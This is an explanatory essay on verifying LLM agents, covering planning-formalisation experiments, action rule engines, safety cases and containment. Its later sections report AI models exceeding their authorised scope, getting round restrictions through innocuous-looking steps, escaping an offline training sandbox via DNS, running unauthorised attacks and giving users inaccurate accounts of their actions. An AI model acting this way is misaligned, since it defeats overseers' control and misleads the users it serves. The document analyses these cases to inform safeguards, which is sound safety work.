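*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) measured how often such translations fail. It compared language models acting as planners, which write the plan themselves, with models acting as formalisers, which translate the task into the planning language PDDL for a classical planning program to solve. In one set of 100 problems, an agent had to find its way through nine rooms to a coin. When the description listed every connection between the rooms, planners solved 98% to 100% of the problems at the first attempt. Formalisers solved 69% to 100%, depending on the model and the instructions.

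DeepSeek-Flash had the worst result. In 30 of its 31 failures, the translation put the agent in the wrong room, typically because the model copied the starting position instead of updating it. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's failures were translations that the planning program couldn't solve. These errors are less dangerous because software detects them immediately, whereas a translation with the wrong room produces a valid plan for a situation the agent isn't in.

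The difference was larger on household tasks in which the agent had to find an object and move it to another room. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved 98% to 100% of these as planners but only 26% to 75% as formalisers. Gemini-3-Flash solved 9 or 10 out of 10 as a formaliser, so the weakness probably comes more from particular models than from using a model as a formaliser.

These results also make the claim that language models can't plan outdated, at least for tasks this small. The case for an external checker doesn't depend on that claim, because the owner of a planner that succeeds 98% of the time still needs a way to find the failures.

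Neither domain includes a rule the agent must not break, so the experiment measures whether agents reach a goal, not whether they comply with a requirement. An agent can also reach its goal by luck with a faulty translation. Huang and colleagues checked 20 successful cases by hand and found none like this, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Guessing the missing facts

The main subject of Huang and colleagues' study is what an agent does when it can't see everything. They removed the connections between the rooms from the description, so that the agent had to discover them by moving. A conservative agent relies only on facts it has read or observed, and plans as far as the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent fills in the missing connections with guesses, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when a move fails. Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics,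 such as "86% of the time, room 2 is directly east of room 1". The ranges cover all three language models:

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 0–0.1 | 4.2–4.5 |
| Aggressive planner | 99–100% | 2.6–3.1 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Aggressive planner with statistics | 100% | 1.5–1.6 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Conservative formaliser | 76–100% | 0.3–1.6 | 4.7–5.8 |
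| Aggressive formaliser | 75–100% | 2.9–3.1 | 3.9–4.5 |
| Aggressive formaliser with statistics | 73–99% | 2.0–2.1 | 3.1–3.6 |

Guessing made little difference to how many problems an agent solved, but it caused many more failed moves. Without statistics, guessing hardly reduced the number of calls to the model. With statistics, aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than conservative ones. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of this reduction may come from better information rather than aggressive planning.

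Formalisers treated the statistics almost as facts. Basic PDDL cannot express that a connection is 86% likely, so the model must either include the connection or leave it out, and it usually included the likely ones. A plan that needs three connections with probabilities of 86%, 84% and 81% works only about 59% of the time, assuming they are independent, but the planning program treats it as certain to work. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes even put back a likely connection after observing that it was missing. A belief-state query would at least require someone to choose how sure the agent must be.

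The same thing could happen with the couple's budget. If the model doesn't know what the hotel charges and fills in a typical price, the solver will use that unchecked price to prove that the trip costs at most $1,400.

Huang and colleagues recommend conservative agents where failures have serious or irreversible consequences, and aggressive ones where statistics are reliable and failures have minor consequences. They also tried hybrids, including one that starts aggressive and becomes conservative after a number of failures. As a planner with statistics, this hybrid averaged about 1.1 failed attempts and 2.7 to 3.0 calls. It is a reasonable compromise for exploring a maze, but it wouldn't help an agent whose first mistake is a non-refundable booking.

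### Checking each tool call

An agent can depart from a plan that has passed every check, so rule engines check the agent's actions when it tries to carry them out. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a user or organisation writes rules in a small formal language. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and an enforcement. For example, a rule might require the user's confirmation (the enforcement) before any payment (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition). When the agent requests a tool call, the engine finds the rules with a matching trigger, tests their conditions and, if they hold, applies the enforcement before the call runs. *AgentSpec* has versions for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

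This ensures that every call that passes through the engine follows the formal rules, whatever the model intended. People can write and review the rules in advance, so each request doesn't need a new translation, though a rule may still fail to match what its author wanted.

The couple could easily write such a rule badly. A rule that blocks any single payment above \$1,400 would not stop an agent from spending \$360 on trains, \$780 on a hotel, \$360 on meals and \$80 on museums, a total of \$1,580. The rule has to add each new payment to the amount already spent and compare the sum with the limit. The agent then can't overspend, but it can be left unable to pay for the rest of the trip. After it has paid for the trains and hotel, only \$260 is left for meals and museums that cost \$440. A shield works backwards from the violation, so it would have blocked the hotel payment, but it would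 have needed a model of what the rest of the trip costs.

Dangerous sequences of actions are harder to describe than a running total. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got round restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable, which OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence, but a monitor that has to infer where a sequence is heading can't be sound in the way a budget check can.

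A rule engine also fails if the agent can act without going through it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the agent used a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

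### Judging whether a model stays within its scope

Many requirements for general-purpose agents concern authorised scope, meaning that the agent should do what the task permits and ask before doing anything else. A user who asks an agent to fix a software bug rarely lists the files it may change or the accounts it may use. Without such a list, a critic, solver or rule engine has nothing to check the agent's behaviour against, so developers mostly rely on training and testing.

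On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint, in internal tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication, although it had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

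OpenAI seems to have treated scope as a constraint here, since the model's greater persistence didn't make up for acting without permission. But the press accounts don't give the standard the model had to meet or how often it failed to meet it, so outsiders can't express the decision as a numerical limit like the delivery robot's 5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets even after the instructions had explicitly put everything unlisted out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that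 an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Stating the constraint more clearly would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already recognised that the action was out of scope.

OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, so the figures describe the model alone rather than the product. The institute noted that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced its behaviour. When a model recognises a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

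OpenAI's own tests of the same model are more varied. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and whether it leaves a planted trap alone. It also describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating real use with the company's internal coding traffic. This test is closer to real use, but it still only bounds the rate of violations.

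The company now wants to combine such evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), describes the procedure. The documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority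 alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

That last rule resembles rerunning a model checker after the building changes, but the argument in a safety case is much weaker than a proof. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues find that the safety cases alignment researchers have produced so far have significant limitations by the standards of established safety engineering. A dissenting report helps only if its author can find the flaw in the argument, and OpenAI learned about its long-running model's behaviour from use rather than review.

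OpenAI still relied heavily on containment in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, a day after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. It also acknowledges that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore cuts its frontier models off from the live internet during training and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the containment holds, it limits what a model can do whether or not the model respects its scope. But once a model works on a customer's computer with real accounts and files, many out-of-scope actions use the same tools as permitted ones, so containment can't block them without also blocking permitted actions.
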